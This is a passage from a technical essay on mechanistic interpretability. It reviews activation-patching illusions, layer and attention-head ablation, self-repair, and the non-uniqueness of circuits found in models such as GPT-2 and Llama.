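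If we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The third value is still 1. The output changed because the variation in the first value, which has no effect on the output, switched on the second, which is normally dormant. The result makes this direction look like the place where the network stores its input, even though it isn't.

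Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to look for a direction in the MLP of layer 8 (counting from 0) that carries the positions of the two names. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the correct name's lead over the other name, but this fell to 13.5% after they took out the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix discards. Patching the MLP's entire activation increased the lead by 8%. Patching along a residual-stream direction that they accept as real removed 140.7% of the lead, so the wrong name came out ahead on average. The figure was still 127.5% after the same correction.

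Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the correction also rejects good directions. In the three-value network, the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ picks out exactly the value that produces the output. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that gives 1.8 instead of 5.

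That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length one, and the patch then gives 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the correction can't be used to distinguish the two directions in this network.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are artificial in such a small example, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the misleading direction and the working one. The boundary condition fails here because which direction counts as the part depends on the choice of axes. They argue that the labels are meaningful in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

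Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP result matters much, because the patch changed the model's preferred name on only 4.2% of prompts. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that several components usually contribute to a behavior, so one that shifts the lead by almost half still matters. Even if researchers confirmed such cases, Wu and colleagues would call them facts about how the network represents information, not illusions.

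*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares patching a learned direction with patching the whole state at the same place, a comparison that doesn't depend on the word "illusion". Patching the direction can have the larger effect. Suppose changing the input moves a state by $(1, 0)$, and the output is the sum of the state's two coordinates. Patching the whole state then changes the output by 1. Patching along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis changes it by 1.207, because this also moves the second coordinate, which the input never changes. Patching the perpendicular direction changes the output by −0.207, so the two effects add up to 1.

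A search that rewards larger effects will choose an effect of 1.207 over an effect of 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen language models and found that, just before the output, DAS trained in the usual way had a larger effect than patching the whole state on almost all tasks. When they trained it to match the whole-state effect, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a researcher has isolated a part more cleanly. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept had a larger effect than patching the whole stream, which removed 123.6% of the lead.

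In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often learned patches work through the wrong mechanism by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which patches depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", the pathways supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of DAS's successes when they showed up as unusual activity in individual neurons. Measuring how far a patched state lay from its nearest natural neighbours was worse than guessing at identifying these cases.

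The results were more reassuring in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful patches did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the directions that carried the real signal from the search. Their method is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the true rates could be higher.

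### Where a specification could come from

All these tests measure a part's influence, but finding an error also requires a specification of what the part should do. Liu and Chen had a specification for their pathways because they had built them, but nobody designed GPT-2's attention heads to meet one.

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) bases four tests for image networks on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of concepts. Fodor argued that concepts must apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts, and act as causes in thought.

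They generated pictures in 18 classes, each with an invented name and a unique combination of layout, shape and outline. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges. They tested five networks: one pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, two from OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and two trained from scratch. They trained simple classifiers on top of each network, some to name the class and others to detect single concepts such as "oval". They also used a tool that removes a concept by deleting the direction that best distinguishes it.

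| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `is_grounded` | The system names the class correctly when only the relevant visual properties change | Passed, with about 98% accuracy |
| `is_token_of_type` | A detector for one concept also works in combinations it was not trained on | Mostly passed, with around 75% accuracy after the least varied training and more after varied training |
| `is_modular` | Removing one concept leaves the others detectable | Mostly passed |
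| `is_causal` | Removing a concept stops the system from using it to name the class | All five networks failed |

The last result is the most informative. After Lovering and Pavlick removed the layout, the detector could no longer reliably find it, but the system still used layout to choose the name with accuracy far above chance. The naming classifier must have relied on something other than what the detector had picked up.

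The fault may also lie in the removal tool, which deletes only information that a linear classifier can read. Deleting more directions didn't help, because it damaged every concept at once. Lovering and Pavlick say they tested the network and the tools together and can't tell which failed. Their pass mark of 75% was arbitrary. Still, the specification came from outside the networks, so they could fail it. The part was less well defined than the specification, because "the representation of oval" meant whatever a trained classifier had found.

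### Can a description become a standard?

Researchers' only descriptions of a particular head in GPT-2 come from observing it. Suppose that, after testing 500 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, they write that the head copies the name of the indirect object. If it copies the giver's name on the next prompt, nothing about the head determines whether it malfunctioned or the description is wrong.

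One reply is that a description can still fail on new evidence if the researcher settles on it before seeing that evidence. Wu and colleagues hold DAS to this standard. They criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only reproduce the answer it was trained on.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a description may predict when a feature is active on unseen text without showing that the feature causes anything, so testing on new inputs alone isn't enough. Interventions help, but many accounts of a part can predict that removing it will do damage. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore want researchers to first state what operation the part performs, then work out what should change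 and what should not, and choose interventions for which rival accounts predict different results.

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that a plausible description can fail such a test. They studied a task in which the model must copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and extracted separate circuits for common and rare tokens from five Pythia models. The circuits looked different, which suggested each specialised in tokens of a certain frequency. But connections found in only one frequency band's circuits also helped on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, so they could have supported the specialisation account if it had been right.

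This reply answers only half of the worry. Bayat Makou and colleagues refuted a description of the circuits without finding a fault in the circuits themselves. Programmers who inherit undocumented code face the same limit when they record its current behaviour and use the record as a test. The test will reveal any later change, but bugs that were there at the start will pass.

In ordinary software, a developer can reasonably count every departure from a function's specification as an error, because programmers write the other functions to rely on it. Changing a head to match its description could make the network's answers worse, because training fits the later layers to what the head actually outputs, including the cases the description gets wrong.

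## Layers and attention heads: parts the architecture supplies

A transformer's designers decide how many layers and attention heads it will have before training starts, so nobody has to search for these parts afterwards. Anyone with the weights can run a layer or head alone on any vectors they choose. But a unit must also do the same job from one input to the next, and training determines that job. Researchers have mostly looked for such jobs by removing or moving layers and heads and measuring how the model's predictions change.

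### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted one layer at a time from four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. They also swapped neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy on a million tokens of text.

This is possible because layers only add to the residual stream. When one is missing, the next still receives everything the earlier layers wrote.

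The 72–95% range doesn't apply to every layer. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and Lad and colleagues suspect that this layer extends the step that turns tokens into vectors. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, but not in GPT-2. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one.

Lad and colleagues propose that the layers work in four stages:

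1. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. The next layers build up information about meaning, with little progress towards a prediction.
3. From about halfway, layers turn this information into candidates for the next token.
4. The last layers remove candidates and noise.

Some measurements fit this account. For example, heads in early layers attend more to the previous five tokens, and near the end of the network, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them. But Lad and colleagues call the evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy. Each stage also covers several layers, so the account doesn't specify what layer 7 must output for a given input.

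Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made larger changes in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranging the middle layers while keeping the first and last few in place. They worked mainly with Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers.

| Change to the middle layers | Effect on benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Skip them | Gradual decline as more layers go |
| Run them in reverse order | Gradual decline, milder than skipping |
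| Run them in random order | Milder still |
| Give them all the same input and average their outputs | Gradual decline, except on mathematical word problems, where it is steep |
| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | Rapid fall to the level of guessing |

The middle layers can evidently use one another's outputs, even when they run in an order not used in training. But they do different work, since copies of one layer cannot replace the rest. Sun and colleagues compare them to painters who pass a canvas along a line, each adding a few strokes.

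Rearranging the layers hurt performance most on mathematics and reasoning, and less on common-sense sentence completion. A researcher who tested only sentence completion would conclude that the order of the layers hardly matters.

### Two tests of whether layers are equivalent

Researchers often describe middle layers as redundant or interchangeable. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) shows that these words cover two different tests. Replacement overwrites layer $i$ with a copy of layer $j$, so layer $j$ runs twice and layer $i$ doesn't run at all. Interchange swaps the positions of the two layers, so both still run.

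Garcia measures each change by how far it moves the model's next-token probabilities. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution, $p_{i \leftarrow j}$ the distribution after replacement, and $p_{i \leftrightarrow j}$ the distribution after interchange. Averaging over prompts,

$$d_{\text{repl}}(i,j) = \max\big(\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i \leftarrow j}),\; \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{j \leftarrow i})\big), \qquad d_{\text{inter}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i \leftrightarrow j}).$$

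Swapping two layers can leave the result unchanged even when replacing one with a copy of the other changes it. Suppose the stream is a single number starting at 0, layer A adds 2 and layer B adds 10. The result is 12 in either order. If a copy of B replaces A, the result is 20, and if a copy of A replaces B, it is 4.

The difference matters when shrinking a model. Garcia used each distance to choose three of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers for removal, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose by 48.1% using replacement and by 10.2% using interchange, or by 15.3% under a variant of interchange that spread the removals out. In Llama-3.1-8B the two methods gave similar increases, 39.1% and 40.3%. Most neighbouring layers in that model can replace each other with little effect, which is not true of Qwen3-8B.

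A claim that a layer is redundant is incomplete unless it specifies the test and the model. Whether a layer is redundant also depends on which other layers are present. In GPT-2 Medium, removing layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which add up to 17%. Removing all three together raised it by 22.3%.

### Why a layer's failure is hard to see

Suppose a middle layer adds nothing to the residual stream, and the model still predicts the same next token 95% of the time. The changed predictions are often as reasonable as the ones they replaced. A researcher who deleted the layer deliberately can count the changes by comparing the model with the original, but a developer whose layer went wrong during training has no original to compare with, only a model that is somewhat worse than it could have been.

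Average scores can also hide greater damage on particular inputs. The most similar pair of layers Garcia found in GPT-2 Medium had an average replacement distance of 0.036 over 100 prompts, but 0.25 on the worst prompt, about seven times the average. Sun and colleagues cite pruning research in which models that had lost whole layers became worse at factual questions and long answers, and further training didn't fix this. A general benchmark may contain few such cases.

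Deleting layers doesn't show the most harm that altering them can do either. Replacing them with copies of the centre layer did more damage than removing them, so a wrong output can be worse than no output.

A layer clearly meets the first of the four conditions, because its boundary is exact. The layer has no specification beyond the shape of its output. It can run alone, and the swapping experiments suggest that middle layers tolerate a fairly wide range of inputs, but a tester still has to get realistic vectors from the earlier layers.

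Running the layers in sequence reproduces the network exactly. But to carry a claim from one layer to the next, an engineer would need, for example, a guarantee about layer 5 that ensures an assumption about layer 6 holds. Nobody has written such guarantees and assumptions for GPT-2's layers.

### What one attention head computes

Heads are smaller than layers, and researchers have had more success in describing what they do. A head's two calculations, where to take information from and what to write, each depend on one combined matrix. The query-key matrix $W_Q W_K^\top$ scores how well two positions match, and the output-value matrix $W_V W_O$ turns the stream at one position into an addition to the stream at another. Write $h_j$ for the stream at position $j$, as a row of numbers, and $\alpha_{ij}$ for the softmax weight that position $j$ gets when the head works at position $i$. Leaving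 out constant terms, the head writes

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j W_V W_O.$$

In the sentence about Mary, John and the drink, a head at the final "to" might assign a score of 2 to the position of "Mary" and 0 to each "John". If we ignore the other words, softmax gives "Mary" a weight of 0.79 and splits the rest between the two Johns. If $W_V W_O$ then converts the vector at "Mary" into one that raises the score for the token "Mary", the head has copied the name. Researchers call such a head a name mover.

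An attention head calculates where to attend and what to write, and either calculation can fail without the other. A head may attend to the wrong name and copy it correctly, or attend to the right name and write something useless. A tester with a specification for each calculation could tell these faults apart, which is not possible from the model's final answer.

### The case for heads as units

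Induction heads come closest to having a specification. Their rule is to find the previous occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. For example, if "ax" follows "w" in a text and "w" appears again later, an induction head attends to "ax" and raises its score as the next token. Anyone can apply the rule to a string of random tokens and work out the right answer without looking at the head.

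In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues tested heads in four models with random strings of this kind. They patched each head's output from a prompt with a repeated string into a prompt without the repetition, and measured how much more likely the expected token became. A similar test with multi-token words revealed a second type of head, which attends to the end of a word and copies its meaning.

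They then ablated the top heads of each type in Llama-2-7B. Without the token-copying heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words. Ablating the word-copying heads instead made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. General damage would not produce this pattern, because each ablation spared the task the other harmed. With 32 token-copying heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences it would normally have repeated exactly. The results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

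Either type of head can copy ordinary English words, so this copying continued after each ablation. A tester who used only English words would have found neither type necessary.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads responsible for broader skills. Testing heads one by one is slow, so they switched off random groups and measured accuracy each time. They then solved for each head's effect, assuming that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, about 100 evaluations were enough, while a step-by-step search for the five most important heads takes 5,120.

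Setting the five heads found for mathematics to zero lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, by 23 to 61 percentage points across six models. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points, which makes it less likely that the GSM8K scores fell merely because zeros were inserted. Two heads accounted for most of the fall in Llama-3.1-8B. Nikankin and colleagues had already found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in an arithmetic expression and the other to the second.

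Bair and colleagues describe these heads as necessary but not sufficient. When they kept the task's heads and removed most of the others, the model performed badly. The five heads are therefore not a mathematics module that someone could test alone.

### Heads with several functions

Bair and colleagues also found what they call universal heads, which they left out of their task-specific results. Removing one head from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on coding and 38 on the general benchmarks. On one coding test, the model then answered every question with the same function for checking prime numbers.

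Heads can still be treated as units despite this objection, just as a function called by many parts of a program can still have one specification. A universal head might do one simple thing that every task needs. Heads that do different things on different inputs are a more serious problem.

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, tested attention heads in four translation-capable models. They forced a head to place 99% of its attention on a chosen word and checked whether the model became better at choosing between translations. Some heads helped with several unrelated pairs of words, across different languages and grammatical problems. Maka and colleagues suggest that these heads' output has a common component that is useful for several tasks, so each head may have a single function that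 nobody has yet described.

They also found heads that consistently attend to a relevant word even though the model's accuracy doesn't depend on it. In EuroLLM 1.7B, they varied the attention of two such heads from 1% to 99% and saw no significant change in accuracy. Knowing where a head attends therefore may not help predict what happens if the head fails.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked inside single heads. They used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

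$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

Each piece reads one direction of its input and writes along one direction of its output, with strength $\sigma_k$. Head 9.6 of GPT-2 small (head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0) is a name mover. Ahmad and colleagues found that the head's first direction responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of a text as to later ones. The seventh direction separates names from words for actions, and the 28th responds strongly to names.

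Ahmad and colleagues masked about 91% of the directions across GPT-2 small. On IOI prompts, the masked model gave the same answer as the full model 77% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. A head's query-key matrix has 64 directions, so IOI prompts probably test only a small part of what name movers can do. It is less certain that each direction is a separate function. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming this, and they studied only GPT-2 small.

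Groups of heads can overlap too. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for heads whose removal makes a model talk like a person with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak in broken fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The search found sets of heads for both patterns, but for the same model and task, typically 54% of the heads in the smaller set were also in the other set.

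The lesions also damaged language on new prompts, but the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 scored answers. The mathematics heads generalized much better. Disabling those found with GSM8K also lowered scores on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points in Llama-3.1-8B. One likely reason is that Bair and colleagues selected heads using 100 questions, whereas the aphasia search used a single answer, and a set of heads that fits one answer may reveal little about any stable function.

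### Self-repair

When researchers remove the three main name movers in GPT-2 small, other heads that had contributed little start copying the name. These backup name movers are part of the larger circuit that Wang and colleagues traced for the task. The removal also weakens other heads that normally make the correct name less likely.

The usual test, which removes one head at a time from the intact model, misses the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used this test to rank the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the three main name movers. A backup ranked above a non-backup in only 60% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking the heads by how much their effects grew after the three name movers were removed raised the figure to 94%.

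McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation between whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. In examples using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. The model's developers had trained it without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so compensation doesn't require training with parts switched off.

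McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a part's importance. The direct effect is what the part itself adds to the answer's score, or logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the part and let everything after it respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since ablation could also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

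Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the gap for individual heads on ordinary text:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Later parts have made up for three-fifths of the loss.

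Experiments with Pythia-1B on a million tokens, and with models from other families, found self-repair for many heads in later layers, meaning that when a head was removed, later parts of the model compensated for it. The repair was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the later parts overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

Some of this compensation involves no backup at all. Before the final scores, layer normalisation divides the stream by a number $S$ that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and every remaining contribution counts for more. For a head with no other parts after it,

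$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

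*The Hydra Effect* also describes late MLPs that cancel part of what attention layers write. Suppose a head adds 1 and a later MLP subtracts 0.6 in response, leaving 0.4. Removing the head also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the total falls by 0.4 instead of 1. The formula counts the 0.6 difference as self-repair, although no other part has taken over the head's work.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that opposition of this kind is already present in the intact model, and that researchers have mistaken it for a response to damage. On the IOI task, all seven heads that followed its predicted pattern were counterweights. This doesn't rule out real backups, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* provides evidence for them. But a small drop after ablation can't show whether a head has a substitute or a counterweight.

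Training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) followed head 9.9, another name mover, during further training on IOI prompts. Self-repair for this head increased steadily, then shifted abruptly. The proposed explanation is that training creates more backups, but the experiments didn't establish this.

### Passing or failing a single head

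Suppose a tester counts a head as necessary if removing it lowers the correct token's logit by at least 0.3. The head in Rushing and Nanda's example fails because the logit drops by only 0.2. If the tester holds all later parts fixed, including the normalisation, the logit drops by 0.5 and the head passes. A backup name mover can fail in the intact model and pass once the main name movers are removed. The head's weights don't change in either case, so whether it passes depends partly on the rest of the network.

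Self-repair can also hide a fault from tests of the whole model. If a name mover stops working and its backups supply "Mary", the model still answers correctly and passes, even though it has lost some of its protection against the next failure.

A model that survives the loss of a head is safer in one respect. But engineers who build in a spare part can rely on it only if they know when it takes over and whether the same event could disable both parts. Self-repair in models is partial and unpredictable. Name mover heads and their backups also read from the same residual stream, so an error from an earlier layer could disrupt all of them at once.

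Testing a head's output instead of the model's final answer keeps self-repair from confounding the result, but it requires a specification of what the head should write. Induction heads have one for repeated random strings, and name movers have a rough one for IOI prompts. Neither specification covers all the text the head will process, and most heads have none.

Heads meet the other conditions about as well as layers do, or slightly less well. The architecture fixes their boundaries, though in many recent models, including all six that Bair and colleagues studied, several heads share key and value matrices. A function may occupy only part of a head or be spread over several heads. A head can run on its own, but only on vectors taken from the rest of the network.

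The case for treating heads as separate units is weakest on composition, because their individual effects don't always add up. Researchers have proved results about a transformer with a single attention head, where no later head can compensate. In larger models, Bair and colleagues' assumption that effects add up is good enough for finding important heads, but it can fail badly for particular heads because of self-repair. Testing a head together with the heads that back it up or counteract it would remove some of these errors, but the tester would have to decide which heads to include because the architecture doesn't specify the group.

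## Circuits: parts defined by a task

Researchers who study circuits use a task to decide which parts to group together. They pick something the network can do, such as finishing the sentence about Mary and John, and look for a small set of parts and connections that can do it without the rest of the network.

### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers first draw the network as a computation graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, plus one node for the input and one for the output. Because the components share the residual stream, each one has an edge to every later one. The graph for GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, counting a head's query, key and value inputs separately.

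Next, researchers choose prompts to represent the task, usually in clean and corrupted pairs, and measure how much each edge matters to the answer. ACDC, an automated method from 2023, works backwards from the output and tries removing one edge at a time. If the model's next-token probabilities change by less than a set threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out. This is slow. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time to extract 75 circuits.

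Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once. It multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted values by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to the edge's value. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted input and the clean one. With either version, the researcher keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects. Other methods train an on/off switch for each edge, rewarding correct answers and penalising the number of edges left on.

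Finally, the researchers run the network with only the circuit's edges intact and the rest ablated, and compare it with the full network. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common score:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ measures the behaviour, such as how strongly the network favours "Mary" over "John". $G$ is the full network, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. If $m$ is +3 for the full network, −3 for the ablated one and +2.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 0.9. Researchers generally look for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.8. A circuit scores above 1 if it favours "Mary" more strongly than the full network does.

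The result of testing a circuit alone depends on which edges the test keeps. A strict test keeps only the selected edges. Most studies use a looser test, which keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one selected edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the edges that their copying circuits shared. Accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher under the looser test than under the strict one, depending on the model. Much of the apparent success therefore came from edges outside the circuit.

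Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand in 2022, before these automated methods existed. The algorithm they described finds the names, discards any that occur twice, and returns the one that remains, much like the small program with `find_names` and `pick_recipient`. In their account, some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, others use this to steer the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary". This explains much more than a list of important heads would. But Bayat Makou and colleagues cite later work in which the circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

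### Four grades of minimality

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, and they often treat the smallest one as the explanation. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a six-node network to show that "smallest" can mean several things. It takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The symbol $\oplus$ (exclusive or) gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so anything combined with itself gives 0. The nodes are

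$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The network outputs $v_1 \oplus v_2 \oplus \dots \oplus v_6$. The equal nodes cancel in pairs, which leaves $x_2$. A circuit is any subset of the nodes, and it is faithful if the XOR of its nodes also equals $x_2$ on all four possible inputs.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
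|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks it | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | $\{v_1\}$ |

The full network is quasi-minimal because it fails without $v_1$, even though $v_6$ does nothing. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ fails if it loses any one node, but it still works if it loses $v_2$ and $v_3$ together. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ fails if it loses either node or both, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$ and neither node gives $x_2$ alone.

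Here, a search that starts from the full network and removes one node at a time can drop only $v_6$, so it stops with five nodes when one would be enough. This happens because adding a node can break a faithful circuit. For example, $\{v_1\}$ is faithful, but adding $v_2$ breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding parts never breaks a faithful circuit, removing parts one at a time leads to a subset-minimal circuit.

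A network can have more than one subset-minimal circuit. This one has five, which are $\{v_1\}$ and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. The circuits $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ share no nodes, and the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either. We can say that $v_1$ produces the answer while the other five nodes cancel out, or that $v_2$ and $v_4$ produce it while the other four cancel out. Choosing the smaller circuit is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't establish that the network really uses $v_1$. If the network had two copies of $v_1$, even the smallest circuit would not be unique.

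### Two circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues found the same ambiguity in GPT-2 small. They found an IOI circuit by training switches that turn parts of the network on or off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. They set everything outside the circuit to zero, which is a harsher test than patching because no information from the rest of the network can reach the circuit.

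| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either one (4.1%). Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. In another experiment with 20 searches, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in any circuit appeared in all 20. The circuits' average accuracy was 99.6%.

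Those few common edges need not be individually essential. Chen and colleagues searched within an 11-edge core of this kind and found three edges that reach 86.7% accuracy by themselves. The three form a path from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output. Removing any one of them from the otherwise intact network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

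When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they couldn't find an accurate circuit for IOI as a whole. With the edges still excluded, they did find accurate circuits when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched separately for each order. The core therefore seemed essential only because they had treated the two kinds of prompt as one task.

Head 10.7 is a surprising member of a circuit that answers "Mary", because Wang, Variengien and colleagues had classed it among the heads that make the names they attend to less likely. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives nothing that would direct its attention to one position over another. It may lower the score of every name in the sentence, and lower "John" more because "John" appears twice. That would rank "Mary" above "John", which is all the accuracy score requires, without doing what the intact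 network does.

A stricter requirement leaves fewer circuits that meet it. Chen and colleagues compared the circuits that a method called Edge Pruning found in repeated IOI searches. When the circuits only had to prefer the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the network's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. Some of the variety therefore comes from using too loose a requirement, though the searches still found different circuits under the stricter one.

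Chen and colleagues also prove that we should expect such variety if the effects of edges roughly add up. For example, if five edges contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a total of 5 is needed to produce the answer, the last edge is enough on its own, and so are 1 and 4 together, or 2 and 3. A network with 32,500 edges has far more combinations, and a circuit doesn't have to match the total exactly as long as the right name still scores higher than the alternatives.

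### One mechanism or several

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 contains many competing mechanisms for the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found circuits that differed in structure, but they think a search can return many versions of one mechanism. They searched for a copying circuit three times, using a fresh sample of the same kind of prompt each time. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. But across their five models, circuits were about as accurate on another sample's test prompts as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Because the task was the same in every run, different edges alone can't be evidence of different mechanisms.

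Bayat Makou and colleagues consider three explanations for the variety: the search may be unstable, many subgraphs of one network may be good enough, or the network may contain several independent routes to the answer. Their results directly support the first two explanations and are compatible with the third, but testing the third would require removing several circuits in a targeted way.

For Chen and colleagues' circuits, that test would first remove from the intact network only the edges in A that are not in B. If B is an independent route, the network should still answer correctly until the test also removes B's own edges. If the network fails after the first removal, B works in isolation but can't take over inside the network.

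In the published figures, removing all of A cuts accuracy to 46.2%, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remain. This is evidence against B being an independent route, but it isn't conclusive, because removing A also removes the 96 edges the two share, and the search chose A so that the network would fail without it.

Researchers could also test whether A's edges help on different prompts from B's. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two separate rules. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, while circuits from repeated searches on the same rule overlapped by 79%. Edges found only for one rule did not help on the other. If A and B were separate mechanisms in this sense, A's edges should help on some IOI prompts where B's do not. This test would miss two mechanisms that always succeed on the same prompts, and researchers would then have to compare their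 intermediate steps.

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

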